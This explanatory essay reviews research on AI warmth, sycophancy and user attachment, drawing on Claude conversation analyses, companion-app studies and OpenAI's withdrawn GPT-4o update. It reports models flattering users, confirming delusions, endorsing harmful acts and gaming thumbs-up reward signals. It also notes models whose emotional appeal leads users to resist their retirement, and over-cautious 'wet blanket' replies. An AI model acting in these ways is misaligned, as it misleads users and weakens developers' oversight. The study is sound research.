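Shi and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of accuracy with better training data. They assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and wrote two versions of the replies. One was warm throughout, and the other was direct for mathematics, firm where the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Even the models trained on the uniformly warm replies kept nearly all of their accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. This is good evidence that a model can learn to sound warm without losing factual accuracy, although training on examples that resemble the tests makes the task easier.

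Honesty under pressure was harder to preserve. One test checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when pressed to. The table shows how often the models stayed honest.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Warm tone throughout | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Tone suited to the task | 42% | 51% | 62% |

Training on a uniformly warm tone made all three models less honest, but matching the tone to the task avoided most of the loss or reversed it. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In the experiment with 15,870 conversations, however, the warm versions were more honest on this test than the versions trained on the original replies.

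The finding about sadness did not generalize consistently either. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions. The remarks made all six model versions they tested more honest under pressure, but made five of them worse at medical reasoning. The untrained Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. A user would notice such a referral at once, unlike a confident wrong diagnosis.

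The two teams agree more about what developers should do than their papers' titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent by default. They suspect that models learn to put warmth ahead of accuracy from people, who often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who reward kindness over correctness. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Shi and colleagues attempted something close to this.

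### Newer models and prompts that keep both

All five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and the rebuttal used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even small models differ in how susceptible they are. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that among 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, an agreeable persona increased sycophancy greatly in some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but much less in others. It recommends adding an instruction to put accuracy first.

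Developers have given mixed accounts of the trade-off. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal, and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The company had a strong reason to check because it had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o earlier in 2025.

Anthropic describes a conflict between making its Claude models friendly and keeping them from being sycophantic. When it had newer models take over old conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. Both models were still far less sycophantic than their predecessor in conversations they handled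 from the start. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, is markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The broadest test of 2026 models changed their instructions rather than their training. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight models talk to a simulated user who sent five messages and pressed for a preferred answer. A separate AI model then judged whether each model had been sycophantic and whether it had failed to acknowledge what the user was going through. For example, a user who insists that the Earth is flat and says his friends humiliated him for it should get both a correction and some kindness.

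With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced these rates sharply but made the models colder. For four models, Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote an instruction that asked for firmness on facts and proportionate warmth. The table gives the failure rates for two of these four models.

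| | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | under 2% |
| GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra: cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 1% |

The combined instruction removed well over half of the sycophancy in these two models without making them colder. They were still more sycophantic than under the accuracy instruction, so some conflict remains. Pulipaka and colleagues also tuned the instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. But much of the sycophancy in current models is evidently not necessary for kindness, and developers could reduce it with a paragraph of instructions.

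Of the sycophantic passages that the judge cited, 94% appeared after the assistant's first reply, once the user had begun to insist. The Oxford study and its rebuttal mostly scored answers to single messages, so they may underestimate how often a warm assistant gives in to someone who talks with it for hours.

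## Signs of attachment in real conversations

In the trials that lasted days or weeks, researchers introduced people to an unfamiliar assistant and observed whether they bonded with it. Some people have already bonded with an assistant, and their everyday conversations can show much stronger attachment than a trial produces. But researchers did not assign these people to become attached, so other differences between them and less attached users may explain how they treat an assistant's advice.

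Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They estimated how often an assistant might mislead people or take over their decisions, and examined whether this happens more when people are attached to it.

### How Claude rated conversations with Claude

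To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models read the transcripts and researchers see only statistics and summaries of similar conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 conversations, or 7%, remained. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described what happened in them. Clio then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The summaries contain illustrative phrases rather than users' exact words.

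Three scales measured the potential for distortion:

- **Beliefs** ("reality distortion"): the assistant could give the user a false picture of the world. Letting a small factual error pass is mild, while confirming a delusion is severe.
- **Value judgements**: the user leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Actions**: the user leaves personal decisions to the assistant, for example by asking it what to write to a boyfriend and sending the reply word for word.

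Four more scales measured "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to accompany distortion but did not count as distortion. Authority projection is treating the assistant's judgement as superior to one's own. Dependency is needing the assistant to get through the day. Vulnerability covers crises, isolation and other distressing circumstances. Attachment ranges from pleasant routines (mild) to remarks such as "you understand me better than anyone" (moderate) and "I don't know who I am without you" (severe). The attachment scale measures how strongly people express attachment, because a single conversation can't show whether a bond lasts.

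To check the ratings, a person scored 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same score 74% of the time and was at most one level off 96% of the time. Attachment was one of the easier scales to score, and actions was the hardest. The check is a weaker test of false alarms in ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately included many conversations that looked severe. Some errors were clear from the summaries, such as the authority projection scale also picking up users who made Claude call them "Master".

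### How often people express attachment

Anthropic gives these approximate rates for each level:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
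| Dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. About 1% of conversations showed some sign of attachment, counting all three levels. Severe attachment was rare, but at the observed rate, an assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day would have about 80,000 that show it.

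These are shares of conversations, not of people. A user who is deeply attached to Claude but only asks it for a recipe would score "none" for that conversation, and a user who declares love for it in ten conversations would be counted ten times.

In the roughly 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, people most often used Claude as a substitute for a therapist. Many others treated it as a romantic partner. The vast majority were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented. Some kept "memory files" to preserve their partner between chats, and grieved when a session ended. In one group of romantic conversations, over half of the users said the relationship was real and not role-play.

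Many of these people turned to Claude for comfort, feared losing it and called it irreplaceable, which are some of the signs Ainsworth looked for. Their statements are much stronger evidence of attachment than a few points on a questionnaire, though they don't prove attachment in her strict sense.

### More distortion where people express more attachment

Moderate or severe potential for distortion was more common in conversations with more attachment. It was also more common at higher levels of the other three amplifying factors, and it rose most steadily with dependency and vulnerability.

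Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the share with such signs rose with the severity of every amplifying factor, and the links with attachment and authority projection were the strongest. One would expect this pattern if attachment leads people to act on an assistant's claims without questioning them.

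Such signs were rare. Claude rated 0.048% of all conversations as showing distorted beliefs and 0.018% as showing distorted actions. These were about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in fifty of those with the same potential to distort actions. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, perhaps because people seldom notice that their values have shifted, or don't tell the assistant when they do.

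Only the scale for beliefs directly concerns errors. The assistant's most common error there was agreeing with what the user already thought, and it seldom invented facts. In one group of severe cases, people suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Most users built on these answers, and few tested them. As in tests of sycophancy, the users had supplied the errors themselves, so they had little reason to doubt them.

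The other two scales measure how much people hand over to Claude, whether or not its advice is bad. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may have read it carefully and found it better than her own. One group with moderate potential to distort actions consisted of people who asked for complete news articles to publish. This is ghostwriting, and it need not involve any error. The researchers compare potential with a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness, but this harms her only if the doctor acts against what she considers her best interests.

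### Other explanations for the link

Claude rated both attachment and distortion from the same text, so a single remark could raise several scores. Someone who writes "you know me better than I know myself, tell me what to do" shows closeness, deference to authority and a wish to hand over a decision. The three scores then rise together even if none of these things causes another.

The rating instructions also make users' scrutiny part of the scale for beliefs. A conversation is rated severe partly because the user hardly objects, and continued objections lower the score. Users therefore seldom push back in severe conversations partly because of how severity is defined.

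Conversation length could also produce a link, because longer conversations give people more chances both to express affection and to accept a dubious claim. The summaries of attached conversations describe anything from a few exchanges to more than 200. Length also makes consequences more visible. Someone who confides in Claude may come back to say that she sent the message and wishes she hadn't, while someone who uses it as a tool may regret a similar message just as much and never mention it. Attachment could therefore increase how often regret appears in the transcripts without increasing how often people feel it.

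Attached people may also talk about different topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Suppose the rate were 8% for relationships and 1% for everything else, whether or not the user was attached. If 70% of attached users' conversations and 5% of other users' conversations were about relationships, the overall rates would be 5.9% and 1.35%. The rate for attached users would be more than four times as high, even though attachment had no effect.

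Loneliness and distress are perhaps the most plausible common cause of attachment and distortion. After a breakup, a person with nobody to talk to may grow attached to an assistant and also doubt her own judgement. Sharma and colleagues examined each amplifying factor separately, so their results don't show whether attachment still predicts distortion among equally vulnerable people. Distortion could also lead to attachment, because people may easily grow attached to an assistant that confirms everything they believe.

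Given these objections, it is unclear how much of the link is due to attachment. The effect of attachment may be small, since relationship-seeking versions of a model raised reliance only slightly in the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues. But few participants in that trial were probably as attached as the people who mourn a lost chat.

Researchers could run a stronger test on the same kind of data by selecting conversations in which Claude made a mistake that users could have checked, then counting how often attached and other users challenged it. They would compare conversations of similar length on the same topic. To identify attached users, they would have to look at users' other conversations as well. Otherwise they would miss attached users like the woman with the lasagne recipe, and the test has to include whether such users question details like the oven temperature.

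### Thumbs-up first, regret later

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which also sends the text to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied their scales to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

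Among users who had apparently acted on the advice, ratings depended on the kind of distortion. Those whose actions had conflicted with their values gave fewer thumbs-up than average. Many had sent messages Claude had drafted to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner, and then met with rejection or a worse quarrel. According to the summaries, they said "it wasn't me", "you made me do stupid things" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

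Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate their conversations higher than average. Some had ended relationships or lost money, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

Both groups had accepted what Claude gave them. The first group usually learned of the mistake from another person's reaction, much as participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned from feedback that their adviser was wrong. The second group kept interpreting events as confirmation of the belief. Neither case shows a user catching the problem by examining the answer.

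The false beliefs are the more worrying case for a company that relies on users' reports, because users praise the answers that the company needs them to complain about. Developers may also train models on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training. Across 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged distorting answers, but it scored them higher in some cases. When a tired user asked the assistant to "just decide for me", it gave a much higher score to a list of commands than to similar advice that left the choice to the user.

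People choose when to press the button, so the ratings are not a random sample, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. Some probably liked the conversation because the advice was good. The researchers broke the ratings down by distortion and not by attachment, so the results don't show whether attached users are more reluctant to complain.

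In the same data, potential distortion and the amplifying factors both became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have sent feedback about simple failures, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the total.

### Trusting a companion's judgement

Users of companion apps are more likely to be attached than users of a general assistant. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated for research. After removing purely role-play conversations, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, they read the conversations themselves, and three to five people labelled each transcript message by message.

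They looked for 14 behaviours that they associate with "emotional overreliance", which they define as relying on an AI compulsively, exclusively or in a way that reduces a person's autonomy, whether or not its advice is wrong. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages with these behaviours, so the totals mostly reflect a few intense relationships.

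One of the 14 behaviours is "parasocial trust", which Nguyen and colleagues define as treating the AI's advice or judgement as a credible guide in personal matters. It appeared 201 times in 22 transcripts, or about a fifth of the total. The category is broad, because merely asking for advice counts. A separate category, "emotional deference", appeared 87 times in 13 transcripts and covers people who let the AI settle important personal questions, such as whether their feelings are justified.

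One man repeatedly asked a Character.AI character called Psychologist what to make of a change in his relationship with a girl he liked, and whether he should still try to see her. A woman whose stepfather had violated the family's boundaries trusted the opinions of her chatbot, Lexa. She took its advice to talk to other people about her problems and said this had helped. Another woman relied on a chatbot called Gackt for advice about her boyfriend and told it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible."

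The woman who took Lexa's advice apparently benefited from relying on it. But attached users can also object strongly, at least when an answer hurts or disappoints them. The woman who held Gackt responsible gave it great authority but also argued with it. When it kept blaming her own emotional patterns for her troubles, she replied that she was not naive and did not need rescuing. Another user became furious when his Replika asked for his name just after he had told it that his wife was cheating on him.

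These users were objecting to a lack of care or attention. A person could be quick to notice coldness in a companion and still miss a wrong fact, but the study can't test this because none of its 14 categories records whether a user checked an answer or corrected a factual error. The category for distress at the AI's behaviour explicitly excludes ordinary mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues found harm connected with the AI relationship in 12 transcripts, most often negative emotions and dependency. Parasocial trust coincided with harm 21 times, and in 11 of these the harm was dependency. But the categories overlap, much as Claude's ratings do. They use what appears to be a single question from the man who consulted Psychologist as an example of trust, deference and dependency.

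Not everyone in the sample had formed a lasting bond. Half of the 63 people whose transcripts had usable dates had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours. Some may have trusted the chatbot's judgement from the start, as participants did in short experiments, before they had time to become attached.

### A survey of regular users

Zhang and Sreepada (2026), in *Seeking With Sentiment*, measured attachment with a questionnaire instead of inferring it from conversations. In summer 2025 they surveyed 900 American adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Respondents rated their emotional bond with the AI on four seven-point scales and reported how much they trusted it and how often they asked it for information. The average attachment score was 2.7, so most felt little or no bond.

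People with stronger attachment trusted AI more (β = 0.26). Someone one standard deviation (1.8 points) higher in attachment scored about 0.35 points higher in trust on a seven-point scale. The comparison adjusts for age, education, knowledge of AI and several other differences.

Attached people also sought information from AI more often (β = 0.23). The link was strongest for personal advice (0.30), followed by political information (0.21), health (0.13) and science (0.09). This is consistent with attached users asking an assistant more questions for which they never learn the right answer.

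Attached users' higher trust could lead them to check less, since people in *The Decision to Verify* who trusted chatbots more opened other sources less often. But the links between attachment and trust and between trust and checking are both correlations, from different groups of people, and each could run in the opposite direction. Zhang and Sreepada acknowledge that frequent use may lead to attachment. They use trust to predict information seeking in one analysis and the reverse in another, and a survey taken at one moment can't establish which comes first.

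The survey also had no question about whether people accepted wrong answers. Someone may ask an assistant about her health every day and still check each reply with a pharmacist. Among the children Corriveau and colleagues studied, consulting a source also seemed to be a separate habit from believing it against the evidence.

Attachment was less strongly linked with trust among people who rated their knowledge of AI high. Each additional point of attachment was associated with 0.27 points more trust in this group, compared with 0.35 among people who rated their knowledge low. But attachment was more strongly linked with seeking health and political information among those who rated their knowledge high. The survey did not test their knowledge, so they may be better at judging the answers or may only think they are.

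Zhang and Sreepada found that attachment was more strongly linked to trust among people who worry more about AI's risks, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, although they had expected the opposite. Each additional point of attachment went with 0.42 points more trust among the most worried and 0.29 among the least worried. They suggest that an emotional bond may override concern about risk, in which case general warnings about AI would have the least effect on the people most attached to it. However, people with few worries may already trust AI for other reasons, so attachment would add less to their trust.

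## GPT-4o: when user feedback is the alarm

A user who misses an error can still benefit if someone else catches it, because a company that receives enough complaints can correct the fault for everyone. This worked well with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, and withdrew it within days as complaints spread. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, and again when it retired the model in 2026, thousands of people protested, many because they had become attached to it.

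The April episode is evidence about sycophancy, because the faulty version disappeared before anyone could become attached to that particular version. The later protests do involve attachment.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its updates. In the last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals rate them. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it.

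The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had often found these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model drafts an honest reply and a flattering one. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the thumbs signal, each reply's total is:

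total = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

When w is 0, the honest reply beats the flattering one by 0.8 to 0.6. The two score the same when w is 0.25. When w is 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.65, so training rewards flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher and makes up most of the total.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad increase. Thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI did not say how much.

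### What testers noticed before the launch

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against favourable metrics, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

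The decision is easier to understand from OpenAI's position. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong with a model that behaves oddly. But the favourable user tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to help judge it. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on such a test.

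### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

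Users complained publicly that GPT‑4o had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. On 30 April the blogger Willison (2025) called the fault a big story and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ends with thanks to everyone who had spoken up.

OpenAI also mentions internal signals, so users may not deserve all the credit. But users noticed, without warning, a fault that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not proactively announced the update and had published few details.

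The complaints and the A/B test could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. If 60% of people preferred the new model and 40% found it unbearable, the new model would win the test. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 200 million people would find it unbearable, and complaints from a tiny fraction of them would be enough to cause a public outcry.

Public complaints also carry more information than ratings. A thumbs-down gives no reason, whereas a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea shows other users what to look for. People may recognise flattery more easily in someone else's conversation than in their own.

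### Ten thousand people and one error

When many people see the same error, a company can learn about it even if most of them don't report it. This protects against individual lapses, including any that attachment causes, but how well it does so depends on the kind of error. Suppose anyone who objects to an answer has a 2% chance of reporting it, and attachment lowers that chance to 1%. The figures below compare three hypothetical errors.

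| | People who see it | People who object | Reports at 2% | Reports at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and annoying | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Common and pleasing | 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Rare and annoying | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 |

A company would probably notice 100 complaints about the same fault, so halving the reporting rate does little harm in the first case. In the second case, hardly anyone complains at either rate, and the fault looks no more common than one that only 100 people have seen. The company may even conclude that it has made an improvement, because if 3% of the 9,900 satisfied users press the thumbs-up button, it receives 297 favourable ratings and one or two complaints. Claude's users likewise gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

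A lower reporting rate matters most for rare errors. If 100 people object to an error, the chance that none of them reports it rises from 13% to 37% when the reporting rate falls from 2% to 1%.

The number of reports also depends on who sees the error. If 5% of the 10,000 people in the first case were attached and never complained, 190 of the 200 reports would still arrive. But some errors may appear mainly in long emotional conversations. If 80% of the people who have such conversations were attached and never complained, only 40 would.

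People don't report errors independently of one another, although this calculation assumes they do. One widely shared post can prompt thousands of users to check their own conversations, which makes a visible fault easier to catch than the table suggests. Sharing posts does little to help catch a fault that nobody recognises.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary flattery. They looked at whether AI models tell people they have acted well, and how people judge models that do. *Science* published the study in 2026.

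The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of messages. One set contained general requests for advice. Another contained posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only posts where the forum decided they were. The third set described potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone.

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position. Overall, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's view. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three sets, because it can't be a relative increase for the Reddit cases, which the researchers chose so that human approval was zero. On the general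 requests, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, so the models probably did so more than 80% of the time.

The GPT-4o version in this test dated from November 2024, five months before the update that caused the outcry, so the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured was part of the model's normal behaviour. Users' complaints in April 2025 led OpenAI to restore an earlier version, but that version was not necessarily free of sycophancy. People may notice a sudden increase in flattery more easily than a steady level of it.

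Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments, which had 1,604 participants in the 2025 version of the paper and more than 2,400 in the published version. In the first, people read about a conflict, imagined being the person the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either supported or criticised that person. In the second, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of conversation with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

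The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the supportive AI than with the critical one, in the 2025 version.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
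| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

People who received support also called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who received criticism. They apparently mistook flattery for impartial judgement. This is the second case in the reporting example, where an error pleases the people who see it, so they don't complain.

The experiment with people's own conflicts is harder to interpret than the one with imagined conflicts. Nobody knew who had been right, and the critical AI was instructed to find fault with everyone. Some participants may have behaved well and had good reason to trust that AI less. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives a rough standard for who was right, and people still trusted the supportive AI more. But neither experiment included a balanced adviser, so it is unclear how much of the difference in trust came from liking support and how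 much from disliking criticism.

These encounters were brief, so they do not concern attachment, but they provide some evidence about warmth. In the first experiment, the researchers rewrote half of the responses in the tone of a close friend. The friendly tone did not affect whether people thought they were in the right, but it improved their ratings of the critical AI relative to the supportive one. With a neutral tone, people trusted the supportive AI's morals more by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7. With a friendly tone, that gap almost vanished, and the gap in willingness to use the AI again shrank from about 0.8 to 0.3 points. These results were only just significant, but they suggest that a developer can make honest criticism more acceptable by wording it kindly.

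### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

The dispute continued because OpenAI kept changing what subscribers received when they chose GPT-4o. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the source for this and other details of the dispute. It also reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, and that a member of OpenAI's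 technical staff later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

In its retirement notice of 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share was probably higher among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

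OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary use in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first replacing the model. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access through OpenAI's API. As of Wu's study in August 2026, the latest fixed version there was the November 2024 one that Cheng and colleagues had tested.

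### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts published under #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example by describing it as a friend, and in 13% the writer reported depending on it for work or other practical purposes. These figures include 6% that expressed both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

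Some posts fit Ainsworth's criterion that a bond is with a particular, irreplaceable figure. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others described the model as a source of comfort or regretted not being able to say goodbye. By contrast, one creative professional called the model a business partner and said its sudden removal was a heavy blow to the business.

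Many people also objected to losing the choice. Posts that mentioned this were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Anger about a company's decision is therefore not always a sign of attachment to its product.

Wu studied a much larger collection of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 of the posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The shares below add up to more than 100% because Wu counted up to two reasons per post.

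| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value, including accessibility and equality | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

Relationships were the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention a relationship. The last two rows could include a disabled user for whom GPT-4o worked better than its successors, or a novelist who had spent a year learning to get good drafts from it. Wu's figures do not show how many posts concerned accessibility.

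Protesters often gave practical and emotional reasons together. Of the posts that mentioned personal support or a shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship. This makes it hard to tell whether a protester was defending a useful tool or a bond.

Both studies describe people who chose to protest, and the accounts in Wu's collection posted about ten times on average. Posts for a public audience may also exaggerate grief or outrage. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to classify the posts, and labelled 60% of the intelligible ones as giving no explicit reason.

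In Wu's collection, only 2.3% of the intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai also found few people who described moving to another service, and suggests that many saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. But people who had happily switched would have had little reason to post under #keep4o.

The protesters paid close attention to how the assistant behaved. About 8% of the intelligible posts were mainly about interventions such as switching between models or new safety mechanisms, and these posts often described more rigid behaviour or reduced abilities. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who cried all morning over losing a friend, and another who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. The second user was noticing errors, as user oversight requires, but they were errors in the replacement rather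 than in GPT-4o.

### Grief after a change of personality

Journalists and researchers compared the loss of GPT-4o with bereavement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people who lose an AI companion describe grief comparable to that of losing a person. How they make sense of the loss depends partly on how human they consider the companion and how final the loss seems.

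*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and his colleagues measured the reaction on Reddit. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after each of two changes: the removal of Replika's erotic role-play in February 2023 and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. They analysed 54,861 posts from forums about the two products.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Some users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about the loss of a bond, about 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

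Users would also complain about an unpopular change to a spreadsheet program, so the rise in negative posts alone does not show grief. The posts about a lost relationship are better evidence, but the researchers analysed people's words and did not assess their health. People who post on such forums are also likely to be unusually heavy users. De Freitas suspects that their circumstances, such as having few friends offline, contribute to the reaction, as does the design of the apps.

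Users who are attached to their assistant and fear that a complaint will change it have some reason for that fear, since OpenAI changed GPT-4o after complaints. Nobody appears to have tested whether this fear stops people from complaining.

### Whether attachment weakened oversight

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model intending it, because users who had grown fond of the model would defend it, and the company would find it harder to remove a faulty product.

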